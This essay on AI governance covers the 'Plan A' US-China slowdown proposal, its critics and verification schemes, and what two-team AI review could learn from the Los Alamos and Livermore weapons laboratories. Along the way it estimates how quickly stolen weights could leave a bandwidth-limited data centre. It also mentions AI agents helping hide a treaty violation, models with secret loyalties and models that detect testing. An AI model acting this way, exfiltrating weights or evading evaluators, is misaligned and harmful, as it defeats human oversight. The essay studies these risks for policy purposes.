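In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander describes a plan for which he wrote some of the material. The existing developers would continue to train models and sell access to them, but in monitored data centres and below a limit on capabilities that the United States and China would raise together. In the mid-2030s, development would pause at about the level of the best human experts. Researchers would then use those systems, under close guard, to work on alignment.

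The *AI 2040 transparency plan* would require companies to publish almost everything about how they make their models, with code, experiments and training runs released almost at once. The weights and some training data would stay secret. Anyone could buy computing time to test a model while a company was still training it. To stop people from smuggling out the weights, research data centres could send out only about one megabyte per second, and a public database would keep a copy of everything they sent.

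That limit may protect smaller models less than it seems to. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. At one megabyte per second, a thief with the whole connection could send it out in 23 days. Alexander writes that a theft over the network would take decades, but that would be true only of a model hundreds of times larger. A thief would also have to disguise the data, since the copy would be open to anyone.

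The plan gives several reasons for making research public:

- **Better judgement.** Regulators now depend on technical advice from the companies they regulate. Rival companies have a reason to report each other's reckless conduct, but all of them may oppose rules for the whole industry. Academics and other outsiders could check the evidence if it were public.
- **Less racing.** A company gains little by finding a dangerous shortcut if every competitor can copy it immediately.
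- **Fewer hidden motives.** Outsiders could follow the record of a model's training and look for a secret loyalty.
- **Less concentrated power.** Companies in many countries could catch up. If one government used AI to mislead its citizens, they might be able to consult a model from somewhere else.

Plan A is therefore meant to keep many developers while removing much of the race pressure between them. It would also give a worried researcher many possible employers. But developers that all use the same published methods may share blind spots, which would limit how much having dozens of companies improves error-checking.

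Publication would also help anyone who wanted to cheat. The authors very roughly estimate that about 67% of new methods would leak to secret projects under their preferred rules, compared with about 47% if researchers worked inside a secure area and published filtered reports, and 14% if nobody could leave that area. They accept the extra leaks because they worry more about poor regulation than about secret projects. They acknowledge that companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could not hide the results.

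In comments on AI Futures Project's announcement, a reader objected that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to create a superhuman system on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. The reader wanted to restrict publication to people with security clearances and to place Chinese officials in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones. Another commenter replied that both governments would still learn the method, and either could secretly use it. Kokotajlo said he was open to stricter rules, but that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. The choice depends partly on whether future breakthroughs will need huge amounts of computing power, which nobody knows.

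### Enforcement by threatening data centres

Plan A has an unusual weakness because it mainly pauses software while the number of chips keeps growing. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares the extra chips to dry wood near a fire. Forethought estimates that total computing power will grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and that each tenfold increase would make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion that would have taken a year could take about two weeks. In 2040, it could take less than a day.

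One proposal would let the United States and China destroy each other's computers. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and its chips would stop unless China regularly sent them an encrypted message to continue. Chinese data centres would be in Canada and depend on American messages. A country that broke the deal would lose its computing power.

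Davidson sees three problems. First, the other side would have to detect a violation quickly, because an intelligence explosion might be over before a slow investigation finished. Even a few days could be too long, and millions of capable AI agents might be helping the cheat hide the violation. Second, the other side would have to destroy the data centres before the cheat could defend them or copy out the weights. Third, it would have to be willing to destroy them.

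Davidson worries most about the last problem. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker fears retaliation. Here the same fear would discourage the country that was supposed to enforce the agreement. If China caught the United States cheating and destroyed American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. To prevent a quick recovery, each side would also have to destroy chip factories and much of the other's robot-run industry. China might prefer to start racing too rather than attack.

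China would also lose relative strength by carrying out the threat. In the scenario, it has more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. Each country keeps older chips in reserve where the other cannot destroy them, but China's reserve is only a tenth the size of the American one. Davidson suggests AI systems could carry out the threat automatically. That would make the threat more believable, but even a 1% yearly chance of a false alarm adds up to almost 10% over ten years.

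Davidson would prefer to stop building more chips and let software improve slowly. This would leave less computing power for a cheat to exploit, and governments could add chips later if they needed to. But larger models that reason in readable language are probably easier to monitor than small, efficient ones that don't. He is unsure which approach is safer, though he still thinks the basic case for a negotiated slowdown is sound.

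### Plan A compared with the alternatives

Plan A compares its proposal with four other American strategies. Zvi (2026) summarises them in a short list in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. The last column of the table adds a likely difficulty to each item in that list.

| Plan | What the United States would do | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A: coordinated slowdown | Agree on limits with China | Both countries have to keep and enforce the deal |
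| B: fight China | Sabotage other countries' projects to gain time | China could retaliate |
| C: burn the lead | Use an American lead to work on safety | The lead may be too short, or the leader may not slow down |
| D: race | Develop superintelligence as fast as possible | There would be little time to correct a misaligned system |
| S: shut it all down | Stop frontier development | Governments may not agree to it or maintain it |

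AI Futures Project does not expect the winner of a race to have much of a lead or to slow down by itself, which counts against plans C and D. It is more sympathetic to a shutdown but thinks such an agreement would become unstable. Alexander points out that the nuclear agreement with Iran lasted only a few years, and argues that a pause should be used to make progress before it breaks down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute prefers a shutdown and doubts Plan A would work as written, but thinks the plan might at least produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop.

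Kokotajlo's team puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. Even if it did, Kokotajlo estimates a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to "playing Russian roulette with everyone". These are personal judgements, but they show he recommends the plan as the least bad option rather than a safe one. Critics who think superintelligence is far away, or not especially dangerous, have little reason to accept the plan's drawbacks.

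In one ending of *AI 2027*, the same group's earlier scenario, the United States combines a slowdown with consolidation. The president uses the Defense Production Act to move most of the computing power of five trailing American companies to the leading one. The leader's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%, which lets it replace a misaligned system while staying ahead of China. A small committee of officials and executives ends up with enormous power. Zvi describes that ending as closer to a desperate final gamble than a strategy. Under Plan A, by contrast, the agreement with China comes first, so the United States does not need to merge its companies to protect its lead.

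However, the agreement might not protect the companies from their own government. A reader commenting on AI Futures Project's blog asked why none of the scenarios considered has the US government take over the developers. The reader argued that politicians would be unlikely to leave superintelligence in private hands if they believed it was close and as dangerous as the authors say. This is a serious gap in a plan that relies on dozens of private companies, because public anger at those companies would also make a takeover popular.

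### Bengio's network of laboratories

In a 2023 essay for the *Journal of Democracy*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers behind the October 2026 letter, called for an arrangement between a monopoly and a market. An international network of non-profit laboratories, independent of companies and of any single government, would work on safe AI and on defences against systems that escaped control, while governments regulated private developers.

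Bengio wanted several laboratories so that no single group would control the most powerful systems, and so that the others could respond if one failed or fell into the wrong hands. The laboratories could also try different approaches to safety at once. Because they would sell no products, they would have less reason to hide an embarrassing result or rush a release.

The laboratories in Bengio's network would need very expensive computers to be useful at the frontier, and the governments that paid for the computers might expect a say in the laboratories' work. If one country provided most of the money, its officials could influence every laboratory. The design would work best as a source of independent reviewers if the laboratories had separate funders and did not all train their models on the same data.

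### Slow decisions, China and inspection

International projects often move slowly. In 2006, China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States signed an agreement to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. In 2024, its managers postponed the start of research to 2034. A similar delay might be welcome in a project meant to slow AI down, but it would be dangerous if members had to respond to an escaped AI agent within hours, or if outsiders could overtake them.

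In an emergency, members could let a small technical team stop a model immediately and require a vote before restarting it. This would be faster than waiting for two thirds of the shareholders to agree. An unjustified shutdown would also be easier to reverse than if the chips had been destroyed.

China would be harder to bring in. MacAskill would invite it to buy shares, but even if it bought all 23% on sale, it would not have the more than one-third of votes needed to block a major decision, while the United States could block any decision. China would have to limit its own developers and accept decisions from a body led by its main rival, much as the Soviet Union would have had to in 1946. A share of the profits and access to advanced chips might persuade it to join, but it could also refuse and treat the consortium as an alliance against it.

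Plan A offers China better terms, including an equal part in setting the limits and public research that would help its companies catch up. Alexander thinks China might accept because it is losing the race and would gain from a tie. The same terms make the plan hard to sell in Washington. Davidson warns that if the deal collapsed, China would be in a much stronger position than today, and that a Chinese victory could produce a single global dictator. Other countries would have little say, since Alexander describes them as observers who are only sort of voting members.

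Other critics fear what the two governments might do with so much monitoring. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of the plan accepted that the governments could later switch to a more authoritarian version. The defender added that the plan could still work without its ban on open-weight models and with more privacy for ordinary users.

Some researchers would start with inspection and pursue joint development later, if at all. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that governments could check compliance with many agreements without speculative new technology. If governments made a serious effort, they could be able to verify rules for AI work in data centres within a few years. One scheme would install simple monitoring devices in each data centre and send the sensitive records to a separate computing centre that both countries had checked.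 That computing centre could test whether a company had obeyed the limits without revealing the company's secrets to the other country.

The cost looks manageable. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first devices would cost less than $10 billion in total, and monitoring might add 0.1–1% to the price of a new data centre. Alexander cites an estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips by using sales records and looking for sites with very large power supplies. Plan A estimates that a project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion. These estimates are untested, and better methods could shorten that time. Inspectors also couldn't recall open-weight models, which trail the frontier by only a few months.

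The advisers of 1946 would have objected that inspectors can't tell an innocent plant from a dangerous one. Data centres pose the same problem, since the same chips can run a model for customers or train a forbidden one. But a monitoring device might be able to record which the chips are doing, and training a frontier model currently takes far more computing power than a small hidden site could supply. If both conditions hold, inspection without common ownership could achieve more for AI than the advisers thought it could for the bomb.

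Members of a joint project would need inspectors to enforce the 10²⁷ limit, but governments can inspect each other's data centres while the companies inside remain separate. If those inspections failed, governments would find out before they had put all frontier development in one place. They could begin with steps that require even less trust, such as the incident registry that scientists proposed in October 2026. Kokotajlo himself now thinks the United States should regulate its own developers first and then invite China to match the rules.

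## Two weapons laboratories under one government

A consortium or a national project could employ two teams and have them check each other's models. The American government has had a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons since 1952. It owns all the warheads and both laboratories that design their nuclear parts, Los Alamos in New Mexico and Livermore in California. A third laboratory, Sandia, is responsible for the other parts. The history of Los Alamos and Livermore helps show whether a government that owns everything in a field can still get more than one expert opinion.

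### Why the government founded Livermore

Los Alamos designed the wartime atomic bombs and had no competitor for several years afterwards. The physicist Edward Teller thought it was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb and campaigned for a second laboratory. He failed to convince the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency then in charge of nuclear weapons, so he took his case to Congress and the Defense Department. By late March 1952 he had so many allies that the commission gave in, and the second laboratory opened at Livermore on 2 September.

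J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired the commission's General Advisory Committee, which was wary of Teller's programme. In October 1951 it recommended testing a hydrogen device but still opposed further research on such weapons, according to *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020), a blog history favourable to Livermore. In the traditional account, the commission cared more about improving ordinary atomic bombs and wanted above all to protect Los Alamos. Historians who have since worked in the archives consider that account partisan and incomplete.

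The National Academies, which advise the government on science, give a broader explanation in *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015). Supporters of a second laboratory expected scientists to do better work if equally skilled people challenged them. They also wanted to reduce the risk of groupthink and blind spots, so Livermore had to pursue designs deliberately different from those at Los Alamos. Its first few designs failed in tests in 1953 and 1954, but it was succeeding by 1955. An owner who wants independent ideas may have to accept some early failures.

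The two laboratories resented each other from the start. Los Alamos scientists saw Livermore as radical and possibly dangerous, while Livermore scientists saw Los Alamos as stodgy. Washington Monthly reports that historians think the rancour was probably worth it because competition produced the hydrogen bomb sooner. That is doubtful for the first test, because Los Alamos ran it in November 1952, only two months after Livermore opened. The prospect of a rival may still have hurried Los Alamos along.

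Teller got his laboratory because he could appeal to other parts of the government when the commission refused. A dissenting scientist in a single AI project would need a similar way to appeal to Congress.

### How one laboratory reviews the other

Until 1992, the two laboratories settled most technical arguments with a test explosion. The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and the laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. They reviewed each other's work only occasionally, often after a test had failed.

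After the country stopped testing in 1992, designers had to rely on simulations, old test data and experiments that did not produce a nuclear explosion. Reviews became more frequent and more formal. In 1996 and 1997, separate teams from the two sides independently assessed a Navy warhead, the W76. Officials later replaced full duplication with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome. In 2008 the laboratory directors and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency that now oversees the laboratories, created a standing process for cross-checking.

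When Los Alamos is responsible for a type of warhead, its director sends a team at Livermore questions about the weapon's safety, reliability and effectiveness, under a process the National Academies described in 2015. The Livermore team simulates the weapon's performance with its own software and physical models. The technical teams share all their methods and results, but Livermore's reviewers report directly to the Los Alamos director, not through the designers. After the designers respond, the director draws on both views to write an annual letter to the president about the state of the weapon. Livermore's director uses a Los Alamos team in the same way.

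Other reviewers also contribute to the yearly assessment.

| Review | Who does it | Who uses the result |
|---|---|---|
| Design team's assessment | The laboratory responsible for the weapon | Its director |
| Independent assessment | A team at the other design laboratory | The director who requested it |
| Red team, a legal requirement since 2003 | Experts from all three laboratories, who look for serious flaws | The directors of the design laboratories |
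| Strategic Command's review | Retired weapons scientists and members of the nuclear forces | The military commander, who also contributes to the assessment |

If the two laboratories get different results, their scientists first try to find out why. Any remaining disagreement reaches the president mainly through the letter from the director of the laboratory under review. This weakens oversight because a director who dislikes a finding could play it down. But that would be risky, since people at the other laboratories would know about the finding.

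The laboratories often express their confidence in a weapon as a ratio. They divide the margin, or how far expected performance exceeds the minimum, by the uncertainty in their estimate. In an invented example, a margin of 10 and an uncertainty of 5 give a ratio of 2. If the other laboratory estimated an uncertainty of 8 from its simulations, the ratio would fall to 1.25. The two teams can therefore state exactly how much they disagree. AI developers have no agreed equivalent for the chance that a model will misbehave.

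When routine checks of stored weapons find an unexpected problem that isn't trivial, managers order an internal review if its importance is unclear. If its effect could be serious, they call in reviewers from outside the laboratory.

### The National Academies' study

Congress ordered the 2015 study in a defence law. A committee of scientists and managers with security clearances visited all three laboratories and heard about British and Russian practice. The National Academies acknowledged limits in the study's method. The NNSA sponsored the study, committee members had dealings with the laboratories, and the laboratories chose the speakers. Senior managers from all three laboratories attended each visit, so a junior scientist with a complaint might have found it hard to speak freely.

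The committee judged peer review to be "healthy and robust". Each laboratory took part in about 800 reviews a year, roughly half of them entirely internal. Few had led to major changes of course. The National Academies attribute this partly to the quality of the designers and partly to the work they do before a review. A designer who has to explain her calculations to an expert may recheck them beforehand and find a mistake herself. This is plausible but hard for outsiders to confirm, because they can't count mistakes that nobody reports.

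The committee also looked for problems that reviewers had missed and found no clear examples. This is only weak evidence that reviewers miss little, because without nuclear tests, a flaw that both laboratories overlooked might stay hidden for decades.

Design competition was in worse shape. The laboratories had held no full competition since 1992, and the committee expected that in about a decade they would have no scientists with hands-on experience of designing or testing a nuclear weapon. Losing that experience could eventually weaken peer review too, because the committee defined a peer as someone who could have done the work under review. Some observers also worried that the laboratories were becoming too alike, because staff and managers were moving between them and officials were encouraging them to share software.

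The committee made four main recommendations:

- Los Alamos and Livermore should write short rules for their reviews, which mostly lacked them, and Sandia should use more outside experts.
- The two design laboratories should keep independent skills and continue to use different methods.
- Before a design competition, the NNSA should publish its criteria to the competitors. Experts from each side should be able to criticise the other's work, and the designers should be able to respond, before outsiders see the results.
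- The NNSA should hold regular competitions, perhaps every five years, in which teams build a prototype and test it without a nuclear explosion. The prototype would not enter the stockpile.

The advice about criticism came from a contest in the 2000s to design a "Reliable Replacement Warhead". Each team had to criticise the other's design at a large meeting that included NNSA and Defense Department officials. Both designs improved, but the meeting left resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that the committee could still detect in 2015.

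### Errors that other reviewers caught

The best-known public case of one laboratory correcting the other is from the 1980s. Livermore was working on an x-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that would destroy Soviet missiles in space. According to the National Academies, Los Alamos showed that the concept was infeasible.

In November 1985 the Los Angeles Times editorial *Shadow Over ‘Star Wars’* said that Los Alamos scientists had warned of a serious flaw in the device Livermore used to measure the laser's intensity. An internal Livermore review reached the same conclusion, but the project's managers still planned another test, at a cost of $30 million. Members of Congress asked for a delay, but the Pentagon refused (Los Angeles Times' *Congressmen’s Effort to Delay Laser Test Rejected by Pentagon*).

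Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), then investigated. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986) denied that there had been a design flaw as such, but classification rules prevented the auditors from explaining why. They credited Livermore's own scientists with raising questions about the data. Livermore had presented results to the missile defence office in June 1985 and gave it corrected figures in July. The critics named in the press were peer reviewers or participants who generally supported the programme, and the auditors saw no need to delay the test.

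Scientists inside a secret programme can therefore find and correct an error within weeks, but it is unclear how much Los Alamos added to what Livermore's own staff had found. There seems to be no equally well-documented public case of Livermore catching a Los Alamos error.

The government had more trouble getting an accurate account of the laser's prospects. In December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms control negotiator, that one laser the size of an executive desk could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Roy Woodruff, the Livermore manager responsible for the programme, drafted a correction that called such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that Woodruff not send it, according to GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988). Woodruff made his case to Nitze in person instead,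 but he never got to correct a similar letter Teller had sent to the president's national security adviser.

The GAO's evidence doesn't fully support Woodruff either. He and other Livermore officials had made claims similar to most of those he objected to, and Livermore's scientists disagreed about which were accurate. But the episode shows how much can depend on a director who decides what leaves the laboratory in writing. Having a second laboratory also gave the government more qualified advisers who had never worked on the programme they were judging. Batzel saw no need to correct an earlier letter from Teller to George Keyworth, the president's science adviser, because Keyworth was a physicist who could judge it for himself. Keyworth had led the physics division at Los Alamos.

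In a simpler example, staff at Sandia made a mathematical error in part of a safety system, and in-house reviewers missed it. A reviewer from Britain's nuclear weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found the error, and the Air Force made changes to deal with it. Someone else, with experience of nuclear fuel but not weapons, suggested a better way to study how plutonium ages, and both design laboratories adopted it. These cases support bringing in reviewers with different training as well as maintaining a second laboratory.

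### What the arrangement costs

The government has to pay for two sets of designers, computers and experiments. The National Academies' committee accepted that independent capabilities cost more and thought the benefits probably outweighed the extra cost, but it did not estimate the total. It said its proposed competitions would be fairly cheap, since each would occupy a few dozen staff and use work that the laboratories should be doing anyway.

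Rivalry can also create pressure for new weapons. Cold War competitions led to several new types of warhead, and the laboratories' success in making warheads smaller gave the military new options. The military wanted many of these weapons, so the laboratories were not solely responsible. But designers also need something to design, which led the committee to propose regular prototypes. The committee expected critics to say that the prototypes would help the United States build new weapons quickly and fuel an arms race. Physics Today's *Academies urge new weapons designs* notes that the Reliable Replacement Warhead had raised similar concerns, and Congress cancelled it. Two AI teams might likewise compete to offer their government more powerful models, even without a commercial motive.

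Secrecy keeps outside experts from checking either laboratory. The GAO could not publish the reasoning behind its most important technical conclusion about the x-ray laser. When reporters asked Energy Secretary John Herrington about Woodruff's claims, he said the dispute "needs to be fought out inside the lab" (Los Angeles Times' *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*). Woodruff had resigned from his post in 1985 and later filed a grievance alleging that Batzel had retaliated against him. A scientist in his position could look for work at the other laboratory, but the same government owned both laboratories and the University of California managed them.

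### What an AI project could copy

Common ownership made it easier for the laboratories to see each other's work. The government could give reviewers secret records and pay for their time, and Congress could require red teams. The head of a national AI project could likewise let its teams see each other's records, but could also merge the teams or replace a reviewer who caused trouble. Congress could make either step harder by writing the two-team structure into law, funding the teams separately and receiving reviewers' findings at the same time as the project head.

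Neither weapons laboratory could make money by selling a warhead before the other, which removed one reason to hide faults or skip checks. The laboratories still competed for design work, and reviews caused the most resentment when they were part of a contest. The yearly assessment has gone better, partly because neither laboratory wins it and funding does not depend on it. An AI project could likewise keep safety reviews separate from decisions about which team gets more chips or trains the next model.

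The laboratories' lack of commercial customers would be harder to copy. They do some work for other federal agencies, which provided 18% of Livermore's budget and 9% of Los Alamos's in 2013, but they don't sell warheads commercially. Gibbons quotes two experts who argue that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a widely usable AI capability. An AI project that sold its models would therefore face commercial pressure to release them quickly, which the laboratories have never faced.

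The two laboratories also shared a pool of knowledge, which both helped and hindered review. Reviewers at both had the same evidence from past tests, but they could still reach different conclusions because they used different software and different models of how plutonium behaves. An AI project could share incident reports and test results in the same way, but two teams that started from the same base model would probably miss many of the same flaws.

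AI reviewers would have a large advantage over weapons scientists because they can run a model thousands of times, while the laboratories can't explode even one warhead. But some AI models can detect when they are being tested, a problem that doesn't arise with warheads. Weapons reviewers also have more time, because a warhead stays in service for decades, whereas a leading AI model may be out of date within months. A yearly assessment would come too late for an AI project, which would need reviews before each major training run and before staff began using a new model internally.

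For their members to remain true peers, both AI teams would also have to keep building frontier models, which could be expensive. If the project divided its chips equally, neither team could use more than half of them for its largest training run. A smaller second team would cost less, but it might struggle to understand problems that appear only in the largest models.
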